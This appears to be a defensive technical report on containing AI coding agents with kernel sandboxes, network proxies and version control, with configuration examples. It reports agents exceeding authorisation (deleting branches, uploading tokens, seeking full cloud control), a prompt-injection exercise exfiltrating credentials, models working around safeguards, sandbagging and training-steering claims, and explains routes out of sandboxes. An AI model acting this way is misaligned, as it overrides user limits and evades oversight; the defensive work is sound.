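# How far layered sandboxing and version control can contain AI coding agents in team deployments

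## What a coding agent can change and why it goes wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output until the task is done or something stops it. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the open-source OpenHands. These agents commonly run on a developer's computer under the developer's account, so by default an agent can delete any file the developer could delete and log in to any server whose password the developer has left where the agent can read it. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, and making sure that people can reverse, or at least notice, what it does within those limits.

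*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the permissions, the coordination of sub-agents and the slots for extensions. All eleven systems make some choice about each of these seven parts, but their safety measures differ widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, gives the model a command line and limits little except cost and the number of steps. Codex CLI has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox for three platforms. A team that knows only which model its agents use therefore knows rather little about what they could break.

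### From a request to a changed file

For example, a team of 20 developers might share one repository, which is a directory of files together with the history of their changes, recorded by the version-control program Git. A commit is one saved state in that history, and a branch is a named line of commits where someone can work without disturbing anyone else's work. The shared copy is on a hosting service such as GitHub, and every developer has a copy on a laptop. The team also runs a test database of invented records, which anyone may wipe, and a production database of real customer records.

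Suppose the team has set no limits yet. Its agents can use any passwords and access tokens they find on the laptops. On a few laptops, that includes the production password, which somebody saved in a configuration file during an emergency and forgot. One developer now asks an agent to upgrade a dependency, the library that connects the software to its database, and to fix the tests that fail as a result. The agent is meant to work in its workspace, which is the developer's copy of the repository.

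1. The harness sends the model the request, together with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and often a file of project notes from the repository.

2. The model returns a tool call, which is only text: run the install command for the new version, say. Nothing on the disk has changed.

3. The harness compares the call with its permission policy, the rules that allow a call, refuse it or send it to the developer as an approval prompt.

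4. If the call passes, the harness starts a process. A process is a running program, and it has the rights of the account that started it. It can start further processes, and an install command often does, because many libraries come with set-up scripts of their own.

5. To open a file, start another program or use the network, each process has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel sandbox acts at this point: the kernel refuses a write outside the permitted directories, whichever program attempts it. Egress control, which limits the outside systems a process can contact, acts on its network connections.

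6. The file changes, the harness passes the output back to the model, and the model produces the next call.

The permission policy in the third step acts on a command before it runs, while the kernel in the fifth step acts on what the command actually tries to do. "Run the tests" looks harmless, but tests are programs. If one of them empties a database table at start-up, the danger depends on which database it connects to, which the command doesn't specify.

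In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to record agents' behaviour through two separate channels because the harnesses' built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass the command line. A safeguard that inspects only shell commands would miss edits made with those tools.

A team can also isolate several of these steps at once. A container is an isolated set of processes with its own view of files and network, and it usually shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, with software called a hypervisor between it and the host. In either case, the agent can act freely inside but finds only what the team has put there.

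Version control comes last, after the tests pass, when the agent commits its changes to a branch and pushes it to the hosting service. The service can make the team's main branch a protected branch, which changes only when set conditions are met, such as a colleague's approval. The team can then easily reject a bad edit to the source code, but anything the install command did to the laptop or to a database has already happened.

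### What lies within reach

An agent's blast radius is the most damage that one failure could do, given what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown as people have given agents more access. A year before the paper was written, Anthropic's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but they now describe that access as routine.

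For the team of 20, the things within reach fall into four groups.

| Where the change lands | In the example | How to reverse it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Source code, tests, the list of dependencies | Return to an earlier commit, or to a checkpoint that the harness saved | Files that neither Git nor the harness recorded |
| The rest of the machine | Other projects, system settings, stored passwords | Restore from a backup or reinstall | Anything without a backup |
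| Shared code | Branches on the hosting service | Add a commit that cancels the bad one; push a deleted branch again from someone's copy | Commits that nobody else had copied |
| Outside systems | Both databases, cloud services, public websites | Whatever the system itself provides, such as a database backup | Records newer than the backup; anything the agent sent or published |

The table runs roughly from the most reversible changes to the least. A scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) follows a similar order. Zero is a fully reversible action inside the workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Seven is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, and ten is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. The leak ranks above the deletion even though it leaves every file intact, and a backup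 cannot undo it.

The order is only rough, because how reversible a change is depends on what somebody saved beforehand. The team can rebuild the test database from a script in minutes, but the same command run against production destroys customers' records. In the workspace, teams routinely tell Git to ignore files that contain passwords, to keep them out of the shared history, so a deleted password file may be the only file in the directory that Git cannot restore.

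Qu and colleagues built a test scenario around this kind of file. A user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In the run that Qu and colleagues illustrate, three of the four products tested also deleted the credentials.

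### Five sources of harm

Anthropic's containment article lists user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers as sources of harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature that has a second model approve or block the agent's actions, divides model misbehaviour into narrower categories. Together, the lists give five sources of harm, any of which could make the dependency upgrade go wrong.

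User misuse is the simplest cause. A developer who is tired of a check holding up the upgrade tells the agent to bypass it, or pastes in a destructive command without understanding it, and the agent complies. Anthropic counts carelessness as well as malice as user misuse.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong, for example when it takes a shared resource for a test resource or a colleague's branch for its own. During the upgrade, it might find a database address in a configuration file, assume that the address belongs to the test database, and rebuild the tables there. In September 2026, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files through a similar mistake. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are directory entries that point to another folder. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после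 удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the agent as Claude and reports that the deletion also removed data that could have helped to reverse it.

An overeager action is a step that serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense. Qu and colleagues give a testable definition, under which an operation is overeager if the prompt authorises it neither explicitly nor implicitly and it either changes something or reads from a location marked as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. Reading an ordinary file doesn't count, nor does a plan the agent never carries out.

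Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases in which agents deleted branches on the hosting service after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic classifies all three as overeagerness, though the first could equally be an honest mistake, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. More recently, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and when an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude sought a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that the automatic check stopped both attempts.

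Qu and colleagues measured how often coding agents take overeager actions, running about 7,500 trials over 500 scenarios with four products and six models. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took such actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness around it. On Claude Code, the rate rose from zero to 17.1% when the researchers removed a passage stating what the user had consented to. Every scenario contained a deliberate trap and the approval checks were off, so the comparison between harnesses is more useful than the rates themselves, which do not represent ordinary work.

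In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a second model play the user and supply the tool results for up to three more exchanges. They steered every session into each of three situations with three models, for 900 trials in total. In the first situation, the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. In the second, the file the agent needs to edit is locked. In the third, the user only asks questions and never requests a change.

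Around seven in ten trials got the lowest score for overeagerness, and the agents used the colleague's credential in only 1% to 6% of trials, depending on the model. Scores varied more with the situation than with the model. But Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model, and it kept overriding file locks after the project's instruction file forbade it. The other two models stopped, so whether a written rule works depends on the model.

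Prompt injection is text that diverts an agent from its user's task when the agent reads it. The upgrade creates this risk because the agent will probably read the new library's documentation, and whoever writes that documentation can plant instructions in it. A tool that fetches such pages can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README, the introductory file of a repository, into the model's context. The user can also supply the text unknowingly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Checks that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, since the user had supplied the instruction.

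The fifth source is a model that pursues a goal of its own. In the example, the agent would sabotage the upgrade, or hide a way back into the system, for reasons nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode article that it does not currently see this in practice. It does report overeager actions and honest mistakes from its own use and testing, and it tuned the automatic check to those two. Its evidence on prompt injection comes from exercises like the one above and from outside researchers' reports of weaknesses. For user misuse, it lists typical requests but no particular incidents.

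The auto mode article dates from the Claude 4.6 generation, so its claim about independent goals needs checking against later models. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that it was "very unlikely" that a model had severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that no one had noticed. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safeguards, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that these workarounds were aimed at finishing the user's task.

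N8 Programs (2026) is less relaxed, and collects "sparks of scheming" in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a forum post from the end of November. The examples include Claude Fable 5.2 trying to steer its own training to preserve its values, and GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research. N8 Programs says that these fall short of actual scheming, and none of them involves an agent wrecking a user's repository. Still, they make "not seen in practice" less reassuring.

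An agent can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. The UK AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's own security tests had gone wrong in a similar way. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the tests were supposed to run in isolation, but Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations, and in one case into a production database. Because these were hacking exercises, they are weak evidence of how often ordinary coding sessions go wrong, but they do show the risk of relying on isolation that nobody has tested.

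### Preventing, undoing and detecting

The cause of a harmful action matters less for containment than for safeguards that try to judge intent. If the production password is not on the laptop, the agent cannot use it there, whether a careless developer, a planted instruction or its own initiative led it to try. To a safeguard that judges intent, however, an overeager action looks like sensible problem-solving and a planted instruction looks like a user's request.

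A team can prevent an unwanted change, undo it or detect it. A kernel sandbox, egress control or a permission policy that blocks the call can prevent the change. The team can undo it from a commit, a checkpoint or a backup, and can detect it through a colleague's review, a failing test or a log. Detection doesn't repair the damage, but the team has to detect a change in time to undo it. For example, a backup kept for a week can't reverse a deletion that somebody discovers after a month.

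Prevention disrupts everyday work the most, since every limit will sooner or later block something legitimate. The upgrade needs to download a package, for instance, so a complete ban on network access would stop it at the first command. It therefore makes sense to reserve strict prevention for changes that nobody can reverse. Claude Code's auto mode follows this logic. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that developers can review those edits through version control, and it sends shell commands and web requests to the second model unless a narrower rule already allows them. Skipping the check is reasonable for source code but not for the ignored password file, because a review of the changes won't show edits to that file and an earlier commit won't restore it.

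Disclosure is the hardest case because it can't be undone and may not be detected. If a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The team of 20 therefore needs to protect the production password and the customers' records differently from the source code. Someone can repair a mangled test file with Git in ten minutes, but the password has to be out of the agent's reach before the developer types the request.

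## Restricting files and processes through the operating system

A kernel sandbox can block an agent from accessing a password file without anyone moving the file. Without a sandbox, only a prompt asking for the developer's approval keeps the agent within the workspace. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code's manual mode, a shell command the developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can.

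### How Linux builds the boundary

To open a file, a process makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The kernel normally allows or denies the request based on the account running the process, so an agent's commands, running under the developer's account, can open any file the developer can. A sandbox adds a second check that applies only to commands the agent starts.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can all build this test with bubblewrap, a small open-source program that needs no administrator rights. Bubblewrap relies on two kernel features. A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource, such as the file system, the running processes or the network. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a chosen place in that view, and can make it read-only there while it stays writable for everyone else. Barbaste and colleagues list the options that Codex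 passes to bubblewrap, and the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The harness starts bubblewrap in place of the agent's command. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace, inside which an ordinary account may rearrange its own view of the file system.

2. Bubblewrap creates further namespaces for processes and for the network. The command can no longer see the developer's other programs, and it finds no network to connect to.

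3. Bubblewrap mounts the whole disk in its usual place, but read-only.

4. On top of that, it mounts the workspace and the temporary directories as writable.

5. It mounts a few protected paths inside the workspace, such as `.git`, as read-only again. A later mount covers an earlier one, so this has to come after the workspace.

6. Codex adds a system-call filter and starts the command.

The filter uses seccomp, a kernel feature that runs a short program at every system call to permit or refuse it. The program can check which call the process is making and its raw arguments. When a call names a file, the argument is only the memory address where the process keeps the name. Seccomp can therefore block a whole kind of call, such as opening a certain type of socket, but it can't distinguish between files, so the mounts have to control which files the process can access.

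Landlock, a newer part of the Linux kernel, can also restrict access to paths, without a private view of the file system. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel then refuses those operations everywhere else. This is useful on machines where ordinary accounts can't create namespaces. Codex now keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

Namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock rules pass from a process to its children, and a child can tighten the limits but not loosen them. If children didn't inherit these limits, a library's set-up script could escape them by starting another program.

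### A write that succeeds and a write that fails

Suppose the dependency upgrade has reached the tests on a Linux laptop, with the workspace at `~/app`. The harness starts bubblewrap, which starts a shell, which starts the test runner. When the tests finish, the runner makes a system call to create `~/app/reports/results.xml`. The kernel looks up the path in the runner's view of the file system and finds it under the writable mount of the workspace. It then checks the account's permissions as usual and creates the file, since the account owns the directory. The mount is the real directory, not a copy, so the report appears immediately in the developer's editor.

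Suppose the new library's set-up script tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a list of commands that the shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That line would remain after the session ended and run with the developer's full rights. The kernel blocks the change because the disk is mounted read-only, even though the developer's account owns the file, and returns the error "Read-only file system". On macOS the error is "Operation not permitted". The model can then report the failure or try another way to make the change. If the script ignores its own errors, there may be no message, and the installation will appear to have succeeded.

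### macOS and Windows

macOS comes with a sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, which is a list of rules such as "permit writes under this directory", and starts the command through a system program that applies it. The kernel checks each operation against the profile, and child processes inherit it. The command sees the real file system, not a rearranged one.

A Seatbelt rule can forbid a path that doesn't exist yet, but a mount can only cover a path that exists. On Linux, Claude Code therefore creates an empty read-only placeholder at each missing protected path and removes it after the command. According to Anthropic, killing a session before it removes the placeholders can leave them behind, and later sessions then fail to save the developer's permission choices.

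Native Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. Claude Code runs commands there without a sandbox, and Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex, and Wiesen explains why the alternatives were unsuitable in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer suits programs whose file needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that lacks the developer's own tools and is unavailable on Home editions. Integrity labels, which mark how far Windows trusts a file or program, would have opened the workspace to every low-trust program on the machine.

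Codex instead creates separate local accounts and runs commands under a restricted token, an identity record that makes Windows check each write twice. Windows allows the write only if both the account and at least one identifier on a short list have permission. One of those identifiers exists only for the sandbox. This setup needs administrator rights. OpenAI keeps an earlier version that doesn't, but its network isolation is weaker. Gemini CLI uses the integrity labels that Wiesen rejected. Google warns in *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* that files keep their low-trust labels after the session ends.

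### What the products restrict by default

The same kernel features can protect a laptop well or hardly at all, depending on what the harness turns on. The table compares three harnesses with sandboxes to OpenCode, a popular open-source harness without one. Its sources are Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Google's from August, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June, and the July source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the last three columns apply only after someone turns on the sandbox.

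| Harness | Sandbox on a fresh installation | Commands can read | Commands can write | Protected paths inside the writable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | The whole computer | Workspace, one temporary directory, any directories the user adds | Claude Code's own settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, Git hooks and Git configuration |
| Codex | On | Almost everything | Workspace and temporary directories | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` |
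| Gemini CLI | Off | Almost everything, under the default macOS profile | Project directory | Google lists none |
| OpenCode | Does not exist | Whatever the developer can | Whatever the developer can | None that the kernel enforces |

Gemini CLI also has a separate sandbox for individual tools, with its own switch, so a team should set both explicitly.

The reading column matters most for the team of 20. Build tools need libraries and settings from all over the disk, so the products don't restrict reading by default. If a developer had forgotten a file with the production password in their home directory, a default sandbox would stop the agent from changing it but not from reading it. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block.

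Claude Code and Codex also handle Git differently. Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, so an agent can't commit from inside the sandbox and has to ask for approval. This is inconvenient, but it prevents sandboxed commands from damaging the local history that the developer would use to undo mistakes. Claude Code permits commits and protects only `.git/config` and the hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. When Codex starts in a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode, presumably because edits there would be harder to undo.

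OpenCode relies on its permission policy. By default, it permits almost everything inside the project but requires approval before the agent reads a `.env` file, where projects commonly keep passwords, or touches a directory outside the project. It parses each shell command to find the paths in it, which is more careful than matching text, but a command such as `npm test` contains no paths to check.

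Four other harnesses in the study have no sandbox either: Mistral Vibe, Aider, OpenClaw and Pi. Pi's developers left it out on principle, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and offer isolation as an optional extension instead. Their worry seems fair, given how many parts of a harness the sandboxes below do not cover. But it is a better reason to explain a sandbox's limits than to go without one, because preventing an agent from writing to `~/.bashrc` makes it safer even if its user overestimates the sandbox.

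### A short configuration

The following file turns on Claude Code's sandbox for one repository and hides most of the home directory. It belongs in the repository at `.claude/settings.json`.

```json
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Read(/.env)"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
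      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

- `"deny": ["Read(/.env)"]` stops Claude Code's own file-reading tool from opening `.env` at the top of the project. In this kind of rule, a single leading slash means the project directory. Claude Code also adds the path to the sandbox's rules for shell commands.
- `"enabled": true` turns the sandbox on.
- `"failIfUnavailable": true` makes Claude Code exit at start-up if the sandbox can't run. To refuse to run in this way when a safeguard is missing or broken is to fail closed.
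- `"allowUnsandboxedCommands": false` stops the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.
- `"denyRead": ["~/"]` hides the home directory from shell commands, including access keys and other projects.
- `"allowRead": ["."]` makes the project readable again. The dot means the project directory only because the file is in the project. In the developer's personal settings, it would mean the directory that holds those settings.

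Some tools will stop working because language runtimes and package caches often sit in the home directory. Each one the project needs requires its own `allowRead` entry. Developers can also loosen some of this file's restrictions in their personal settings unless an administrator prevents it.

The precedence of the read rules has also changed. In May 2026, Anthropic documented `allowRead` as overriding `denyRead`, and the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* still described it that way at the end of August. By October, the rule with the narrower path took precedence. Under the older behaviour, the last entry in the file above would probably have reopened `.env` to shell commands. A team should therefore test its own version by trying to read `.env` from a sandboxed command.

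Codex can do something similar with permission profiles, a beta feature. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example that blocks reading anywhere on the disk except the workspace, which stays writable, and a minimal set of system directories that tools need. However, Codex normally ignores the profile if an older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any configuration file it loads, and uses that setting instead. On Linux and Windows, a pattern such as `**/*.env`, which matches every `.env` file at any depth, may also need a depth limit because Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a password file below that limit stays readable.

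### How the boundary fails

The most dangerous failure is a sandbox that never starts. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. This is likely on Ubuntu 24.04, because its default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. In the team of 20, three developers with new Ubuntu laptops could have the same settings as everyone else but no sandbox. With `failIfUnavailable` set, Claude Code would not start on those laptops, and somebody would fix them. It would also not start on native Windows, where the only fix is to move to WSL2 or a container.

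Codex is stricter in some cases. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex warns at start-up if bubblewrap is missing and uses a bundled substitute, though the substitute needs the same permission to create namespaces. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. It also refuses combinations of read and write rules that the Linux or Windows sandbox can't express.

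A developer can check for a missing sandbox by asking the agent to create an empty file in the home directory, which should fail. In Claude Code, the agent has to run the command itself, because commands the developer types at the harness's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox and would succeed whether or not the agent is sandboxed.

Exceptions weaken a sandbox more gradually. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In the mode that bypasses prompts, the retry runs without one. It is also easy to miss that existing permissions carry over. A rule that permits every `curl` command, perhaps added months ago to avoid prompts about downloads, also approves `curl` outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI makes narrower exceptions. When a command is blocked, it asks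 for specific extra permissions, such as access to one more directory, and grants them for a single run.

Permanent exclusions carry more risk because they apply without anyone reviewing each use. Docker, the most common container program, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Neither do most database drivers, because they don't use the proxy through which sandboxed commands reach the network. The team's tests use the test database, so they may well fail on the first day. The obvious fix is to add the test script to the list of excluded commands, but the script then runs with the developer's full access. Because the script is in the workspace, the agent can edit it and then run it outside the sandbox without breaking any rule.

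For a tool excluded from the sandbox, Anthropic suggests adding a rule that prompts the developer before every run, and advises the developer to review the script each time. If the tool only needs to write to one more directory, making that directory writable is better than excluding the tool.

Large parts of a harness also run outside the sandbox by design. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but not the built-in tools for reading and editing files, user-configured hooks, or local tool servers. These servers are separate programs that give the agent extra abilities, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A `denyRead` entry for a folder of keys stops `cat` from reading them but doesn't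 stop the harness's own Read tool, which is why the configuration above needs a separate rule for `.env`. Codex's permission profiles likewise don't cover MCP servers, app connectors or browser control.

A tool server is the bigger worry for the team. Suppose a developer installs one that answers questions about the production database, and gives it the production password. Even if the agent's shell commands cannot read that password, the agent can still send queries through the server, which runs with the developer's full access. The only local remedy that covers all these parts is to run the whole harness inside a boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine.

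Unix sockets create a similar hole for shell commands. A Unix socket is a connection point, usually with a file path, through which programs on one machine exchange messages. The sandbox limits the process that sends a message, but not the service that receives it and acts on it. Docker's background service commonly runs with administrator rights, so Anthropic warns that allowing access to its socket effectively gives a sandboxed command the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets with an optional seccomp filter, but the sandbox starts even if the filter is missing. The `/sandbox` panel in Claude Code shows whether it is missing, so every developer on Linux can check there once.

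### Rules that change while a command runs

All the rules described so far are fixed before the command starts, which works poorly for some commands. Suppose one script installs the new library and then runs the tests. The installation has to download packages and write to the library directory, but the tests should do neither. A fixed policy has to allow both for the whole run, or the script will fail.

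*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that divides enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor, a separate process that watches the sandboxed program. The kernel enforces rules that don't depend on the program's behaviour. Landlock limits which directories the program can read and write, and a seccomp filter blocks some dangerous system calls outright. For rules that depend on run-time details, Sandlock uses a seccomp feature that pauses a system call and notifies the supervisor, which can permit the call, refuse it or carry it out on the program's behalf. A harness can attach its own code at this point, for example to cut off the network when the script starts the test runner.

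Another thread in the same program could change a paused call's arguments after the supervisor checks them and before the kernel reads them. For network connections, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to connect, so a later change has no effect. Sandlock leaves file path permissions to Landlock, where the problem doesn't arise. Before a program starts another, Sandlock freezes every process that could change the arguments, and refuses the call if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng still treat a program's name only as a hint that a new phase has begun, because hostile code can rename a tool or contain its own version of it. The actual restriction therefore has to be the loss of network access.

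Operating-system restrictions added little delay in tests. On one workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker took about 44 times as long in total, and Wang and Zheng put bubblewrap at roughly 30 milliseconds. An agent can run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each would be noticeable. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, the round-trip time rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still negligible next to a call to a language model.

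The evidence on security is thinner. Sandlock passed ten checks, such as refusing a read outside the permitted directories, but these were simple tests by its developers, not attempts to break out. It also requires Linux 6.12 or later, and on older kernels it fails closed instead of silently enforcing fewer restrictions.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox run

Now suppose the sandbox starts, nobody has excluded anything, and the agent writes only to the workspace. While fixing the tests, it adds a line to a script that the package manager runs after every installation. The kernel correctly permits the write, since editing such files is part of the agent's job. When the developer later runs the install command in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full rights, which include reading the production password and using the network.

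The main risk that remains when a kernel sandbox works as designed is that an agent can write a file that later runs outside the sandbox. A process's limits pass to its children but not to the files they leave behind. OpenAI therefore tells Codex users to treat changes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shared directories as sensitive, because other tools or people may run them later. Often nobody has to type a command, since editors and Git tools load project settings automatically.

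In July 2026, security researchers showed that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could all cause actions outside their sandboxes through outside programs that trusted the agents' output, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Cursor and OpenAI have released fixes. Google judged the two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them.

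The most direct defence is to make sensitive paths read-only. Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings, agent definitions and hooks in the workspace and the directories above it, because a command that could edit those files could grant itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox. In the workspace, it also protects shell start-up files and the settings folders of common editors. An `allowWrite` entry can't lift this protection. That requires switching off the sandbox's file restrictions altogether, which repository settings can't do. Codex protects fewer paths, but a profile can add more. One of OpenAI's examples adds `.devcontainer`, a folder that tells an editor how to build a development container.

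Because of this protection, `git checkout` fails inside the sandbox when a colleague's branch changes a protected file. The error message is "unable to unlink old", and the developer has to switch branches in another terminal. A team that sees this error every day will be tempted to approve requests to retry outside the sandbox without reading them.

No list of protected paths can be complete, because a useful agent has to be able to edit tests, build scripts and the application itself. The developer can also sandbox the first run of these files after the agent edits them. The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's sandbox, and Anthropic publishes Claude Code's sandbox as a separate package that does the same. Sandlock can hold back a command's file changes until somebody has reviewed them, then apply or discard them.

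The team of 20 could require developers to run the upgraded project in the sandbox first, and in an ordinary terminal only after reading the changes. Git's list of changes leaves out ignored files, so the developer also has to check the installed libraries, which the next test run will execute.

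## Limiting network access and credentials

A default sandbox lets an agent read the forgotten production password. The agent can do damage with it only by running a command that sends it to somebody else or logs in with it, and both require network access.

File limits and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic points out in its sandbox documentation. If a team restricts only files, an agent that has picked up planted instructions can send out every key it can still read. If the team restricts only the network, the agent can edit a start-up file or a system program, which may later run outside the sandbox and connect to the network. Even with both limits, the agent has to reach some services to do its job. Its credentials (the passwords, access tokens and key files that prove who is calling) determine what it can do there.

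### How a request leaves the sandbox

Codex starts with no network access on a developer's machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June 2026. For tasks that need a download, such as the dependency upgrade, Codex and Claude Code can send the traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands can't change its rules.

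Suppose the team's project is in JavaScript and the agent runs `npm install` to fetch the new database library.

1. The kernel sandbox leaves the command no direct route to the network. The harness gives it the proxy's address in environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes to its children. Most download tools use them automatically.

2. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The hostname is readable, although everything that follows will be encrypted.

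3. The proxy compares the hostname with its rules. It refuses a forbidden host and accepts a permitted one. If no rule mentions the host, the proxy refuses, or the harness shows the developer an approval prompt.

4. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address and connects to it.

5. The installer and the registry agree on an encryption key, and the proxy passes data in both directions without being able to read it.

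Some proxies also check the address in the fourth step. Docker gives the example of a request to `localhost`, a name that refers to the computer making the request. The name passes the first check if the policy allows any host that has no rule of its own. The proxy then finds that the name resolves to 127.0.0.1, which is in a blocked range, and stops the request.

A program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, simply fails to connect.

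When Claude Code prompts a developer about a new domain, the developer can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. Permanent approvals accumulate, so after a few months the allowlist may contain hosts added for one forgotten task. An administrator can set `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which refuses new domains without prompting the developer.

Like the rest of the sandbox, the proxy covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's web-fetching tool has its own domain rules. Codex's web search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder to plant text for a particular agent to find, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

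### Codex's matching rules

A small difference in a network rule can open or close a large part of the internet to an agent. OpenAI documented these patterns in June.

| Pattern | Hosts it matches | Hosts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | That host only | `api.example.com` |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains such as `api.example.com` | `example.com` itself |
| `**.example.com` | `example.com` and its subdomains | Every other domain |
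| `*` | Every public host that no rule denies | Local and private addresses |

A deny rule always overrides an allow rule, and with no rules the proxy blocks every outside destination. The single `*` works only as an allow rule, and OpenAI warns that it amounts to broad network access. An undated copy of the proxy's README, *network proxy*, describes a version that rejects the single `*` even as an allow rule, so a team should test the pattern on its installed version.

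Codex blocks local and private addresses unless somebody adds a rule for `localhost` or the exact address. It does this because programs on a laptop or an office network often accept requests from any caller that can reach them, and a database on a developer's machine may not require a password. A wildcard rule doesn't lift the block, and neither does a rule for a hostname, because Codex looks up the hostname's address and blocks the request if that address is private. If the team's test database is at `testdb.example.com` on the office network, the rule has to contain the database's IP address.

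The setting `allow_local_binding = true` lifts the block more widely. OpenAI (2026) uses it in a sample configuration from its own Codex deployment to let Codex interact with `localhost`. The same sample allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own subdomains, and denies `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can publish text. Codex asks for approval before it contacts an unfamiliar domain.

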